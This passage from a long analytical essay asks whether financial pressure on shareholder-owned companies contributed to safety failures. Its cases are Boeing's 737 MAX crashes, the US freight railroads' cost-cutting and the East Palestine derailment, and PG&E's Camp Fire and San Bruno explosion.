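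Langewiesche also pointed to the state of Indonesian aviation. According to the extract in *Why two 737-MAX airplanes crashed a year ago* (Braverman, 2019), the country's fatal accident rate grew to 15 times the global average from 2003 to 2007, and the European Union and the United States banned its airlines in 2007. Those figures were more than a decade old when the Lion Air aircraft crashed.

If crews and maintenance were the main cause, the 737 MAX should have been much safer at airlines from countries with better safety records. Both crashes fit that pattern. MIT News' *Study* describes research by Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra that sorts countries into three groups by airline safety. Indonesia and Ethiopia are in the worst group, where deaths per passenger boarding in 2018–2022 were 36.5 times as high as in the best. But two crashes are a small sample. If airlines from the worst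 group had made 30 percent of all 737 MAX flights, there would have been a 9 percent chance of both crashes happening to them even if the risk were the same at every airline.

Sullenberger and others reply that manufacturers must design for the pilots who will fly the aircraft. A veteran American pilot told MacGillis that "pilots shouldn't have to be superhuman." Boeing also had an interest in blaming the airlines, and ProMarket cites an analysis in which the company's version at first prevailed in the media. Better maintenance would probably have prevented the Lion Air crash, but poor maintenance does not explain why one bad sensor could repeatedly force the nose down.

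### Only two large manufacturers

In 1993 the US deputy defense secretary told the heads of military contractors to merge their companies because defense spending was falling after the Cold War. The writer Matt Stoller, quoted on DSHR's Blog, connects Boeing's purchase of McDonnell Douglas to this policy. The merger left airlines with two suppliers of large airliners.

With fewer rivals, Boeing had less to fear from unhappy customers. When customers canceled nearly 800 orders in 2020, Boeing cut the price of the 737 MAX and sold it to the discount airline Ryanair, as Dollars & Sense points out. Hughes adds that another company would probably have taken over a business with Boeing's failings, but Boeing's size and antitrust law made that impossible.

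The duopoly alone does not explain Boeing's decline, because Airbus was part of it too and did not decline. Airbus is even safer from a takeover than Boeing, since France, Germany and Spain together own enough shares to block one. Edmund Schuster, a professor of corporate law at the London School of Economics, told Hughes that "the failing one was the one more exposed" to takeovers and activist investors.

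The crashes can be blamed on both fierce competition and too little of it, because Boeing faced them at different times. In 2011 airlines could still move new orders to Airbus, which put Boeing under pressure, but that pressure eased as Airbus's waiting list grew. Proponents of the shareholder-value explanation can easily accept this account, since a duopoly lowers the penalty for poor quality and shareholder-value management gives executives a reason to exploit that.

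### Boeing before 1997

Boeing's engineers made a comparable mistake long before the merger, when they designed the 737's rudder control system in the 1960s. As with MCAS, a fault in one component could make the flight controls counteract the pilots' commands. A 737 crashed near Colorado Springs in 1991 and another near Pittsburgh in 1994, killing 157 people in all. The National Transportation Safety Board eventually concluded that a valve in the rudder's control unit had most likely jammed, turning the rudder the opposite way from the pilots' command.

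The production breakdown of 1997 is also hard to blame on McDonnell Douglas's managers. Boeing tried to raise output faster than its workers and suppliers could manage, and that autumn it stopped the 737 and 747 assembly lines for several weeks. Boeing had planned the increase before the merger took effect in August.

The old Boeing also took large financial risks. It bet three-fifths of its assets on the 707, its first jet airliner, according to a Fortune article that McMillan quotes.

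According to Dollars & Sense, Boeing put 76 percent of its total spending into new equipment in 1990 and gave 23 percent to shareholders. In 2017 it put 9 percent into new equipment and gave 66 percent to shareholders. The comparison exaggerates the change somewhat, because Boeing was starting the 777 program in 1990 and launched no new design in 2017.

Boeing made fatal design mistakes before 1997, when it was still an engineers' company. Such mistakes could still have become more likely, or harder to correct, after that.

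### Airbus as a comparison

Airbus is the closest thing to a control group. It is also publicly traded, builds similar aircraft and, like Boeing, chose to put new engines on an existing airliner. It has had a bribery scandal and lost a great deal of money on the A380, its giant airliner. Many of its A320neos have also spent long periods on the ground because of a recall of Pratt & Whitney engines.

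Airbus managed its finances more cautiously than Boeing. According to Hamilton (2023), in *Pontifications*, it paid shareholders a fraction of what Boeing did and kept €10 billion in reserve. Hughes also credits Airbus with a better relationship with its workforce. Since Airbus is publicly traded too, a stock-market listing is not enough to produce Boeing's problems, although heavy payouts might be.

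Airbus is now moving somewhat closer to Boeing's old policy. It announced €5 billion of buybacks in July 2026 and began them in November, with a final date of 31 July 2029 (Cross, 2026, *Airbus begins €5bn share buyback programme*). Boeing bought back shares faster, spending $9 billion in 2018 alone. AIN's *Airbus Walks Line Between Shareholder Returns and Clean-sheet Ambitions* (2026) found little evidence that Airbus's engineering is getting worse, although some observers fear that the company is copying Boeing. Airbus has ample cash for research and plans to launch a successor to the A320neo by 2030. Launching it on time would show that a manufacturer can buy back shares and still invest in a new design.

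Airbus also differs from Boeing in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of payouts. Governments own part of Airbus, and it was fitting new engines to a design about 20 years newer than the 737.

### Whether flying became less safe

Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) covers accidents through 2025. The table shows the accidents that destroyed an aircraft and killed someone.

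| Aircraft | Fatal losses | Per million departures |
|---|---|---|
| 737-100 and -200 (1960s) | 51 | 0.87 |
| 737-300, -400 and -500 (1980s) | 21 | 0.27 |
| 737-600 to -900 (1990s) | 11 | 0.08 |
| 737 MAX | 2 | 0.27 |
| Original A320 family | 14 | 0.07 |
| A320neo family | 1 | 0.04 |

Each generation of the 737 was safer than the one before until the MAX, whose rate is more than three times its predecessor's. New generations should normally be safer, and Airbus' *Fatal Accidents* credits their technology with part of the long fall in accident rates. The A320neo's one loss says little about its design, because the aircraft hit a vehicle on the ground, according to Thomas (2024), in *What Are The World's Safest Aircraft?*

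The MAX's rate is based on only two crashes, and its figures imply about 7.4 million departures. If the MAX had been as safe as its predecessor, Boeing could have expected 0.59 fatal losses over that many departures, and the chance of two or more would have been about 12 percent. The rate alone is therefore modest evidence that the MAX was more dangerous. The discovery that the same software, MCAS, contributed to both crashes is much stronger evidence. The rate also understates the risk of the original design because it includes the years since Boeing repaired MCAS.

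Flying became safer overall. By Boeing's figures, the worldwide fatal accident rate was 60 percent lower in 2016–2025 than in the previous decade. Barnett and Torra put the risk of death at one per 13.7 million boardings in 2018–2022, down from one per 7.9 million in the preceding period, even though the later years include both MAX crashes.

These worldwide figures don't settle the argument about Boeing, because airlines, regulators and other manufacturers also improved safety, and many of the aircraft in service were older designs. Boeing's two main new airliners since the merger are a better test. The MAX had two fatal crashes early in its service. The statistics list no fatal losses for the 787, but they exclude the Air India crash because its cause was undetermined. Two models are too few to establish a general decline in the safety of Boeing's designs.

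### Whether Boeing failed its shareholders

Some defenders of shareholder value think Boeing's leaders served shareholders badly. In View from the Wing's *Boeing's Crisis*, the travel writer Gary Leff argues that a share price usually reflects all the cash a company can expect to earn, so serving shareholders means making aircraft that airlines want to buy. Boeing instead had to discount aircraft and faced limits on how many it could build. Leff blames a series of bad business decisions rather than capitalism.

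Boeing's share price gives this argument some support. In the five years to January 2024 it almost halved, while Airbus's rose by almost 60 percent, according to Daily Maverick (2024). But that comparison starts in early 2019, after a long rise in Boeing's shares. Long-standing shareholders who sold before the second crash did very well. Hughes thinks shareholders did not intervene because Boeing was giving them cash and the price was rising.

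The buybacks earned a poor return for a risky investment. Hamilton calculated that the shares Boeing bought for $43.5 billion between 2013 and 2019 would have been worth $52.6 billion in April 2023, a gain of 21 percent over four to ten years. By 2022, Boeing was also paying $2.5 billion a year in interest and other debt costs.

Proponents of the shareholder-value explanation reply that executives gained even when long-term shareholders did not. According to Financial Times (2019), buybacks since 2013 raised Boeing's 2018 earnings per share by 20 to 25 percent, and managers whose pay was tied to such measures gained the most. Pistor points out that a later chief executive received a 45 percent pay rise after failing to fix the company's problems.

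Investors also welcomed Calhoun's 2022 announcement that Boeing would put off a new aircraft. Aboulafia thinks Calhoun was in effect telling airlines to order the A321neo, the largest version of the A320neo. Airbus took more than 1,300 orders for it in 2023. If Aboulafia is right, the share price was a poor guide to Boeing's long-run value, which is a serious problem for Leff's argument.

*What is Stock Market Short-Termism?* (Roe, 2022) describes how the chemical company DuPont released a toxic chemical for six decades while making Teflon. The pollution harmed people outside the company, but shareholders who held the stock throughout made money, even though DuPont was eventually caught. Boeing's crashes, by contrast, cost its long-term shareholders heavily, although the victims and their families suffered the worst of the harm. Myopia or bad judgment therefore explains the crashes better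 than profiting from harm to others does. In September 2021 a Delaware court let shareholders proceed with a lawsuit accusing Boeing's directors of neglecting safety.

Leff's argument is strong against the idea that Boeing served its shareholders too faithfully. It is weaker against the financialization explanation, because a company can use its share price and payouts as its main measures of success and still make its owners poorer. Boeing pursued similar financial goals under several chief executives, and investors often approved, so the way the company measured and rewarded success probably mattered as well as the judgment of individual executives. Replacing a few executives would therefore probably not have been enough to fix the problem.

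### Which explanations compete

| Explanation | What it explains best | Relation to the financialization explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | The choice of new engines in 2011 | Competes, unless earlier cost-cutting left Boeing unable to respond in time |
| Certification rules | The effort to avoid simulator training and play down MCAS | Competes, unless profit targets made Boeing less willing to pay for training |
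| Weak regulation | Why the FAA did not catch the flaw | Combines |
| Engineering error | The single sensor and the assumptions about pilots | Competes, unless financial pressure kept colleagues from correcting the mistakes |
| Airlines and pilots | The faulty sensor on the Lion Air aircraft and the crews' difficulty in recovering | Combines, but reduces Boeing's share of the blame |
| Market structure | Why poor quality cost Boeing so few customers | Combines |
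| Bad management | The losses of long-term shareholders | Competes if the executives' judgment was at fault, combines if their financial targets misled them |

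## Freight railroads: cost-cutting, activist investors and accidents

Boeing has only one close rival, so the large US freight railroads make a better comparison. In 2021, six of the seven said they had adopted the same cost-cutting strategy. Investors had forced it on some of them, while others chose it themselves.

### Precision scheduled railroading and the operating ratio

Precision scheduled railroading aims to lower a freight railroad's costs relative to its revenue by using fewer staff and locomotives and often longer trains. Hunter Harrison, who led several large railroads, developed it. Railroads that use it try to send cars by more direct routes and handle them fewer times on the way, which lets the railroads close some yards. Each company has its own version, according to *Freight Rail* (2022), a study by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs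 for Congress.

Investors judge the results by the operating ratio, which is operating cost divided by revenue. A railroad that takes in $10 billion and spends $7 billion has a ratio of 70 percent and a profit of $3 billion. If it cuts its costs to $6 billion, the ratio falls to 60 percent and the profit rises by a third.

Like return on net assets, the operating ratio can improve while a company earns less. Suppose the railroad with the 70 percent ratio drops traffic that brings in $1 billion and costs $900 million to carry. Revenue falls to $9 billion and costs fall to $6.1 billion. The ratio improves to about 68 percent, but profit falls by $100 million. A railroad can also lower its ratio by charging more, which need not affect safety.

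### The investors' campaigns

Canadian National began using Harrison's methods in 1998, without a campaign by outside investors. The hedge fund Pershing Square brought them to Canadian Pacific in 2012, when it won a shareholder vote to change the board and Harrison became chief executive. In 2017 Mantle Ridge, a fund started by a former Pershing Square partner, persuaded CSX to hire Harrison, and CSX adopted his methods that year.

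Norfolk Southern adopted its own version of precision scheduled railroading in 2018 and 2019. In 2024 the investment firm Ancora argued that managers had implemented it badly, and shareholders elected three of Ancora's candidates to the board. Ancora also criticized the company's response to the 2023 derailment in East Palestine, Ohio. The derailment happened before Ancora's campaign, so the campaign could not have caused it.

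These campaigns are much more direct evidence of investor pressure than anything at Boeing, where no outside fund replaced the chief executive to impose a particular strategy. But railroads also had other reasons to cut costs. The average operating ratio fell from almost 88 percent in 1990 to 73 percent in 2010, before Pershing Square's campaign. Union Pacific also adopted precision scheduled railroading without a comparable fight, although its executives may have wanted to avoid one.

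### What the railroads cut

GAO compared the seven railroads in 2011 and 2021.

| Measure | 2011 | 2021 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average operating ratio | 73 percent | 62 percent | −11 points |
| Revenue minus operating costs | Almost $18 billion | Over $28 billion | +58 percent |
| Employees | Almost 159,000 | Just under 115,000 | −28 percent |
| Locomotives in service | 24,730 | About 23,600 | −5 percent |
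| Railcars owned or leased | About 358,000 | About 243,500 | −32 percent |

The railroads also carried about 11 percent less freight, measured in tons times miles, so the 28 percent drop in employees was a drop of about 19 percent per ton-mile. The deepest cuts were among people who maintain equipment, whose numbers fell by almost 40 percent, partly because shippers now own and maintain more of the cars themselves.

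CSX and Norfolk Southern each cut their staff by 39 percent. BNSF, the only one of the seven that did not report adopting the strategy, cut its staff by 9 percent. BNSF belongs to the holding company Berkshire Hathaway, so an activist fund cannot buy a stake in the railroad itself. The contrast suggests that the strategy led to deeper cuts but does not prove it. CSX began reducing its workforce in 2015, two years before Harrison arrived, and Canadian National, which had used his methods the longest, did not shrink its US workforce in this period.

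All seven railroads ran longer trains. At one, average train length grew from 5,250 feet in 2011 to about 7,000 feet in 2021. At another, the share of trains over 10,000 feet rose from less than 3 percent in 2017 to more than 25 percent in 2021.

Employees and federal inspectors told GAO that conductors now did some of the checks that trained mechanics used to do before a train left the yard. Federal rules allow this if the railroad has determined that the employee can spot defects. Union representatives and inspectors said that staff got no extra time to check longer trains and could miss defects. One union official said that a railroad had cut classroom training for new engineers and conductors from 18 weeks to six.

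Capital spending peaked at $16.7 billion in 2015 and fell to $10.2 billion in 2021. Part of the fall came after the railroads had bought equipment for positive train control, a legally required system that automatically stops trains before certain collisions and derailments. But operating profit in 2021 was roughly $28 billion, nearly three times capital spending, which left ample money for taxes, interest and payouts to shareholders. If the operating ratio had stayed at 73 percent, operating profit that year would have been roughly $20 billion.

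### Accident rates and the choice of denominator

The Federal Railroad Administration, which regulates railroad safety, told GAO that its data for 2011 to 2021 were inconclusive. Accidents and derailments per million train-miles rose and fell at every railroad. The agency found no statistically significant relationship between when a railroad adopted the strategy and how many accidents it had, although accidents increased briefly at some locations. One railroad said its derailments rose while staff learned the new methods, then fell below their earlier level.

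Longer trains can raise the derailment rate per train-mile even when the number of derailments stays the same. Suppose a railroad has 20 derailments over 10 million train-miles, a rate of 2 per million. It then carries the same freight on trains twice as long, which travel 5 million train-miles. If it still has 20 derailments, the rate doubles to 4 per million, but the rate per ton of freight carried one mile does not change. Critics who cite train-miles can therefore make a railroad with longer trains look worse than it is. Total accidents can also mislead, since a railroad that cites them can look better in a year when it carried less freight.

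The results for 2011 to 2021 are also weak evidence that the cuts were harmless. Officials pointed out that neglected equipment can take years to wear out enough to cause an accident. The statistics also mix the effects of staff cuts, the pandemic and new technology, such as positive train control. Inspection records are inconclusive too. The agency assessed 60 percent more violations of the limits on working hours in 2021 than in 2011, but employees had also been complaining more, which leads inspectors to look harder.

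### Whether longer trains derail more

Railroads report the length of trains that derail, but there is little public information about the length of trains that arrive safely, which makes it hard to tell whether longer trains are more dangerous. In *The Relationship between Freight Train Length and the Risk of Derailment*, Madsen, Dillon and colleagues addressed this gap by using collisions in which a driver tried to beat a train across a road crossing. Drivers can rarely see how long an approaching train is, and a freight train of any length takes too long to stop, so the trains in these collisions should be close to a random sample of those using the line.

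The researchers matched 1,073 derailments from 2013 to 2022 with 1,585 crossing accidents in the same counties and years. They estimated that a train's odds of derailing are proportional to its number of cars raised to a power of about 1.15. Doubling a train's length multiplies its odds of derailing by about 2.2 (2^1.15), but the railroad then needs half as many trains, so the total odds rise by only 11 percent (2^0.15 ≈ 1.11). Replacing 50-car trains with 200-car trains raises the total odds by 24 percent.

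If each car added an equal risk of a broken wheel or bearing, β would be about 1, and the way a railroad divided its cars among trains would not affect total derailments. The case against long trains depends on β being greater than 1, and the study's evidence for that is weaker than it appears. The standard error of 0.10 gives a 95 percent range for β of about 0.95 to 1.35, so doubling train length could do anything from reducing total derailments by 3 percent to increasing them by 27 percent. Madsen and colleagues give a range of only 10 to 12 percent for this increase, which is inconsistent with their standard error.

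The study has other weaknesses. Its method underestimates the risk of long trains if drivers are more willing to race them because they expect a longer wait. The researchers also could not tell whether the trains were loaded, and loaded trains derail more often.

Even if the central estimate is right, recent changes in train length may have only a small effect on derailments. Increasing the average length from 5,250 to 7,000 feet would raise total derailments by about 4 percent. Madsen told Scientific American that derailments are uncommon. Longer trains also save fuel and labor, so a railroad with no shareholders might choose them too.

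An average across long trains can hide which ones are dangerous. The National Academies' *Long Freight Trains* (2024) examined trains longer than 7,500 feet, though its committee noted that the effects of length do not change abruptly at that point. The committee's main safety concern was long trains that mix different types of car. If a railroad puts light or empty cars in the wrong place, the forces between cars during braking can push them off the track. The committee wanted railroads to plan these trains more carefully and analyze the risk systematically. A railroad can therefore reduce the danger without returning to short trains, but this takes time and skilled staff.

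### The East Palestine derailment

On 3 February 2023, 38 cars of a 151-car Norfolk Southern train derailed in East Palestine. Hazardous chemicals spilled and burned, and more than 2,000 residents had to leave their homes. Three days later, responders who feared an explosion released and burned vinyl chloride from five tank cars. The NTSB found that this had been unnecessary.

The derailment began with a wheel bearing on the 23rd car, which overheated until the axle broke. Trackside detectors had measured the bearing three times. It was 38°F hotter than the surrounding air at the first detector, 103°F hotter at the second, about ten miles on, and 253°F hotter at the third, almost 20 miles after that. Norfolk Southern did not normally stop a train for a bearing less than 170°F above the air temperature, so the crew received no alarm until the third detector, when it was too late.

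The second reading did send an alert to a monitoring desk at the company, but staff there did not notice it immediately. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Accident Investigation Summary Report HQ-2023-1813* (2024) concluded that the desk's procedures and the number of people on duty may have contributed to the accident. This is the closest either federal investigation came to blaming a staff shortage. But the NTSB concluded that the train would have derailed even if someone had seen the alert immediately.

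If the NTSB is right, another employee at the desk would have made no difference, but a lower alarm threshold or more closely spaced detectors might have. The NTSB's *Recommendation Report* (2025) reprints its list of safety issues, which begins with the trackside system's failure to identify the hot bearing in time. More detectors cost money, but that does not show that managers had rejected them to improve the operating ratio. The NTSB did not name precision scheduled railroading or the train's length as a cause. Inspection cuts are also an uncertain explanation, because damage inside a bearing is hard to see from outside.

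The accident is a clearer example of external harm than the 737 MAX crashes, because the residents were not Norfolk Southern's customers and could not respond by switching to another railroad. The company later agreed to a proposed settlement with the federal government worth more than $310 million, without admitting wrongdoing. It expected to spend $244 million on safety through 2025, including more bearing detectors, according to Insurance Journal (2024).

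### The railroads' reply and events through 2026

All seven railroads told GAO that the changes had either improved safety or not affected it overall. They argued that new technology let them work safely with fewer people and that running fewer trains creates fewer chances for an accident. Their trade association points out that long trains have run for decades while the industry's safety record improved. This counts against predictions of a general collapse in safety, but better track and equipment could have hidden an added risk from longer trains.

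Railroads can also say that they kept investing. Even in 2021, the lowest year of the period, they spent about 14 percent of their revenue on track, equipment and other assets.

More recent figures favor Norfolk Southern's side of the argument. The company reported that its train accident rate fell by more than 29 percent in 2025 and its injury rate by 15 percent, though these results were preliminary. *Industry-leading safety gains highlight Norfolk Southern’s latest quarter*, a company article by Previch, reports no mainline derailments in the last quarter of that year and also praises "rigorous cost discipline". The improvement came after Ancora's candidates joined the board, so investor pressure does not always make a railroad less safe in the short run. But it also followed a notorious accident, close attention from regulators and a settlement that required safety spending, any of which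 could explain it.

New rules have addressed staffing more than train length. The Federal Railroad Administration required large railroads to set up programs to reduce fatigue in 2022, and set minimum crew sizes in 2024. The Railway Safety Act of 2023, a Senate bill written after the East Palestine derailment, would have led to rules on train length, but rail safety legislation had stalled in Congress by June 2024.

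Union Pacific and Norfolk Southern want to merge in an $85 billion deal that would create the first railroad to cross the whole country. Workers, shippers and rival railroads oppose it, according to *Regulators Finally Poised to Review America's Biggest Rail Merger* (Baratta, 2026). The Surface Transportation Board, which regulates the business side of railroads, set a schedule for its review in August 2026. In September it unanimously refused to dismiss the application without a review. Union Pacific (2026) announced that decision along with a promise of lifetime jobs for members of one union. The board also ordered the companies to publish their data on how the merger would affect employees, according to Progressive Railroading's *STB orders UP-NS make employee impact data public*.

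The merger could reduce the railroads' risk of losing customers, as the merger with McDonnell Douglas did for Boeing. Many shippers already have access to only one railroad. But the two networks are mostly in different halves of the country, so few shippers would lose a direct choice between them.

### The four links at the railroads and at Boeing

| Link | Compared with Boeing | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
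| Goals | Stronger | Investors changed boards and executives, and some railroads set a target ratio of 60 percent |
| Resources | Stronger | Staff numbers fell sharply, above all in maintenance |
| Decisions | Weaker | The evidence is mostly testimony from employees and inspectors, without internal documents like Boeing's |
| Accidents | Much weaker | Accident rates are inconclusive, and the NTSB did not trace East Palestine to the cuts |

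Boeing's aircraft spending stayed fairly steady during its large buybacks, so critics have to argue about what it would otherwise have spent. The railroads' staffing records, by contrast, show a large cut, and BNSF, which did not adopt the strategy, gives a rough idea of what a railroad might have done without it. But BNSF's derailment rate also rose and fell, and the available figures do not clearly separate it from the six railroads that adopted the strategy. Investors can evidently force deep cuts at a hazardous business without a visible rise in its accident rate for several years.

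## PG&E: dividends, deferred maintenance and wildfires

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) is a shareholder-owned utility that supplies gas and electricity to a region of about 16 million people in northern and central California. Investigators traced the deadliest wildfire in the state's history to a worn steel hook on one of its towers. It is much harder to establish that PG&E left the hook there because it put its shareholders first. The railroads' critics, by contrast, can document investor pressure but struggle to connect it to accidents.

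### From a worn hook to 85 deaths

The Camp Fire killed 85 people and destroyed 18,804 buildings, including most of the town of Paradise. At 6:15 a.m. on 8 November 2018, equipment at both ends of the Caribou-Palermo transmission line, which went into service in 1921, detected a fault and cut the power. A hook on one of the towers had broken. It had held a string of insulators that kept a live cable away from the steel, and the cable left burn marks on the tower. Fifteen minutes after the fault, a PG&E employee saw fire nearby. PG&E and the state regulator's staff agreed on most of these facts in the California Public Utilities Commission's *Settlement Agreement Between Pacific Gas and Electric Company*. State fire investigators also identified a second ignition point, where vegetation had touched a local power line, but PG&E did not accept that it was a separate fire.

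In June 2020 PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter and one of unlawfully starting a fire. In a 92-page summary of the grand jury investigation, prosecutors blamed "a corporate culture of elevating profits over safety", KPBS reported. The company still maintained that it valued public safety above all else. Prosecutors considered charging individuals but decided they lacked the evidence, according to KQED. The fine was only about $3.5 million, but during its bankruptcy PG&E had also agreed to $25.5 billion in settlements over this fire and earlier ones.

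### Why inspectors missed the wear

PG&E's crews had not climbed the tower since at least 2001. They had inspected it from the ground five times, most recently in 2014, but the hook was about 47 feet up. The company's manual required climbing only under specific conditions. In the seven weeks before the fire, crews climbed about 80 towers on the line, but not this one.

The regulator's investigators concluded that climbing the tower could have revealed the wear and that "timely replacement could have prevented" the fire (Claims Journal, *PG&E Could Have Prevented Deadly California Fire, State Says*, 2019). They also found that PG&E had broken its own rule on climbing towers with recurring problems, since wear was visible on the tower's arms (NBC Bay Area). Someone had bolted new plates to those arms to hold the hooks, possibly before 2000. PG&E believes this may have been a repair for worn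 metal, so its crews had probably seen that parts of the tower were wearing out.

PG&E also knew that hooks could wear dangerously. In 1987 its engineers tested two worn hooks rated for 30,000 pounds, and both broke at 11,500. PG&E's *Response to Follow-Up Questions re CPUC Report on Camp Fire* (2019) lists eleven cases of worn hooks or plates since those tests, out of hundreds of thousands in use. The company had recorded only two hook failures in the previous ten years, neither apparently caused by this kind of wear.

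Before the fire, inspectors had reported about as many serious faults on the Caribou-Palermo line as on similar lines, but inspectors on the ground could easily miss a worn hook. When crews examined the lines with climbers and drones after the fire, they found more serious faults on Caribou-Palermo than on any of the others, and 29 faults on it needed immediate attention.

PG&E could have afforded closer inspections. After the fire, it examined about 50,000 transmission structures in areas of high fire risk. It put the cost, excluding repairs, at $225 million, or roughly $4,500 a structure. The total was a little more than a quarter of the dividends it paid in 2017. Repeating the inspections every five years would cost about $45 million a year. The inspections would have paid for themselves if they had cut the chance of a $25.5 billion loss by one percentage point. PG&E therefore had a good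 financial reason to climb and inspect its towers, provided its managers understood the risk.

### How a regulated utility makes a profit

PG&E cannot simply charge what customers will pay. Regulators set its rates to bring in a yearly amount, R:

R = C + D + T + rB

C is operating costs, including maintenance; D is depreciation; T is taxes; B is the value of the utility's equipment after depreciation; and r is the rate of return that regulators allow on B. The formula includes maintenance at cost, with no return for the utility, whereas new equipment raises B and earns a return for decades.

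In 2008, shareholders supplied 52 percent of the capital in PG&E's gas transmission business, and regulators allowed them a return of 11.35 percent. They would earn about $5.9 million in the first year on $100 million of new equipment, but nothing on $100 million of maintenance.

However, regulators set rates in advance, based on a forecast of costs. If PG&E spent $10 million less on maintenance than forecast, it could keep the savings until regulators next set its rates. After tax at about 41 percent, the savings would also be worth $5.9 million. A small cut in maintenance could therefore add as much to one year's profit as a large investment.

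These incentives differ from Boeing's. A new factory lowers return on net assets, at least at first, while a new power line adds to the capital on which a utility's shareholders earn the allowed return. PG&E's shareholders could have profited from replacing the Caribou-Palermo line if regulators had approved the cost. The financial temptation was to leave old equipment in place without paying for close inspections, or to wait for approval before improving it. After an earlier disaster, a panel of experts asked a PG&E leader what would do most to improve safety, and the leader said it would be the ability to recover the cost of improvements from customers.

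### The San Bruno explosion and its audit

That disaster was the explosion of a PG&E gas pipeline in San Bruno, near San Francisco, on 9 September 2010, which killed eight people. The NTSB, which also investigates pipeline accidents, traced it to a badly welded section that PG&E had installed in 1956 and to an inadequate program for finding such flaws (KQED).

The Independent Review Panel (2011) listed "overemphasis on financial performance" among five faults in PG&E's culture. The others were too many layers of management, too few leaders with technical experience, concern for appearances and insularity. In 2007, PG&E had named the safety of its gas and electric systems as one of its ten gravest risks, but the panel found that it had not followed through.

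The regulator's staff also hired auditors to compare what PG&E spent on gas transmission and storage with the amounts built into its rates. *Rebuttal Testimony of Gary Harpster* (Harpster, 2012) defended the audit against Matthew O'Loughlin, an expert PG&E had hired.

| Measure | Harpster, for the regulator's staff | O'Loughlin, for PG&E |
|---|---|---|
| Operations and maintenance, 1997–2010 | $40 million under | $19 million over |
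| Capital spending, 1997–2010 | $117 million under | $262 million over |
| Average return on equity, 1999–2010 | 14.3 percent | 14.6 percent |
| Revenue beyond what the allowed return required, 1999–2010 | $435 million | $480 million |

The experts agreed that the business was very profitable relative to the return of about 11 percent that regulators had allowed. They disagreed about whether PG&E had underspent. O'Loughlin's maintenance figure includes $22 million for responding to the explosion. Without that amount, the $19 million of overspending he found becomes underspending of about $3 million.

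Even by Harpster's count, the maintenance shortfall was only 4 percent, and equal to about a tenth of the surplus. Much of the surplus came from customers who paid to store or borrow gas, and PG&E kept those profits rather than using them to lower bills. Some of the money may have covered losses elsewhere in the company rather than dividends. The surplus was largest in 2001, at $132 million. PG&E filed for bankruptcy that April, during California's electricity crisis.

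A second audit covered the smaller pipes that serve homes. The auditors accused PG&E of shortchanging safety work but could not say exactly how it had spent the money instead. Claims Journal reported in 2013 that PG&E disputed some of the findings and said it had recently spent more on improvements than customers had paid for. The two audits are fair evidence that PG&E's shareholders could gain from underspending on safety, but neither covered power lines, so they don't show that this happened on the Caribou-Palermo line.

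### Judge Alsup on dividends and trees

In 2016 a jury convicted PG&E of safety violations related to San Bruno, which put the company on probation under a federal judge, William Alsup. At a hearing in April 2019, Alsup said that PG&E "pumped out $4.5 billion in dividends and let the tree budget wither", according to KQED's *Judge*. The $4.5 billion must cover several years, since PG&E paid $925 million in 2016 and $798 million in 2017 (Christie, in *U.S. judge orders PG&E to hold dividends*), although another report of the hearing gave it as one year's dividends. Alsup barred further dividends until PG&E met its targets for clearing trees near power lines, including about 375,000 trees that year.

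In July, after The Wall Street Journal reported that PG&E had repeatedly delayed work on its transmission lines, Alsup ordered the company to explain the dividends. PG&E replied that it had paid $5.1 billion in dividends between 2012 and 2017 but raised $6.5 billion from investors. It argued that many of them would not buy a utility's shares without a steady dividend, and that rates alone could not pay for all its operations and new equipment (Courthouse News).

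PG&E's answer is partly convincing. Over those six years investors put in $1.4 billion more than they took out in dividends, while Boeing in its buyback years paid out tens of billions of dollars and raised almost nothing from new shares. But this explains how PG&E paid for new equipment better than it explains why the company did not climb its towers to inspect them, since it could include routine inspections in the costs that customers paid.

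PG&E also denied neglecting its lines. It said it had spent between $140 million and $294 million a year on transmission work from 2008 to 2018, according to The Press Democrat's *PG&E rejects report it ignored power line wildfire threat*. Its dividends averaged $850 million a year from 2012 to 2017, roughly three to six times its stated annual spending on transmission work. PG&E had planned work on the Caribou-Palermo line after a recommendation in 2010, but said this was to correct the spacing and height of the cables. The tower where the fire began was not on the list for replacement. If that is right, finishing the project on time might not have prevented the fire, though workers on the line could have noticed the wear.

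PG&E did put off a smaller job on the same tower. In 2009 it ordered the replacement of a connector, a different part from the hook, but did not complete the job until June 2016. Its records contain no explanation of why it missed the final deadline.

Alsup's criticism of the tree budget applies more to the fires of October 2017 than to the broken hook. The regulator's staff investigated 17 of those fires, many of which began when trees or branches hit power lines. Alsup found that PG&E had "knowingly" left dangerous trees standing (Courthouse News). But in the cases where the regulator's staff alleged violations over trees, PG&E's inspectors had marked only one of the trees for work in the previous five years. So most of these trees were not in a backlog of known hazards. A better inspection might have caught decay in some of them, but experts found no defects in others. More money for cutting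 trees would have helped only if inspectors had also chosen the right ones.

### Weather and the regulator

Drought and a warming climate dry out vegetation, which helps explain how far the Camp Fire spread but not why the hook broke. PG&E's nearest weather station recorded wind of about 10 miles an hour that morning, close to the line's yearly average, with gusts of 36. The wind may have been stronger at the tower, but years of wear had left the hook too weak to withstand it.

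PG&E could also point out that regulators approved its rates and had the power to demand better inspections. The expert panel found that the state regulator had only 18 positions for gas safety. Staff in those positions had to inspect the large gas companies and more than 3,200 small systems, such as those in mobile home parks. After San Bruno, the NTSB's chair, Deborah Hersman, accused regulators of "blind trust" but also said that PG&E had "exploited weaknesses" in their oversight, according to NBC Bay Area (2011). Weak regulation gave PG&E more room to neglect safety, but it doesn't explain why the company did so.

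### PG&E and other utilities since 2020

PG&E left bankruptcy in mid-2020. The California Public Utilities Commission's *SED Staff Wildfire Investigations* lists the wildfires that utilities have since reported as possibly involving their equipment.

| Utility | July 2020 to December 2022 | January 2023 to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| PG&E | 11 | 5 |
| Southern California Edison | 10 | 10 |
| San Diego Gas & Electric | 2 | 1 |
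| PacifiCorp | 2 | 1 |
| Liberty | 1 | 0 |

PG&E's reports fell by more than half, even though the second period is a year longer, while Edison's did not. This is modest evidence that PG&E's safety work has helped. The numbers are small, a report does not prove that the utility caused the fire, and the list does not adjust for weather or network size.

PacifiCorp is the most useful comparison for testing the financialization explanation. Like the railroad BNSF, it belongs to Berkshire Hathaway, so its managers have no share price of their own to protect. It still reported three possible fires, even though most of its network is outside California. Not having its own share price did not prevent such incidents, but three are too few to compare its safety with PG&E's. The list covers only investor-owned utilities, so it does not show whether publicly owned ones, which have no shareholders to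 pay, do better.

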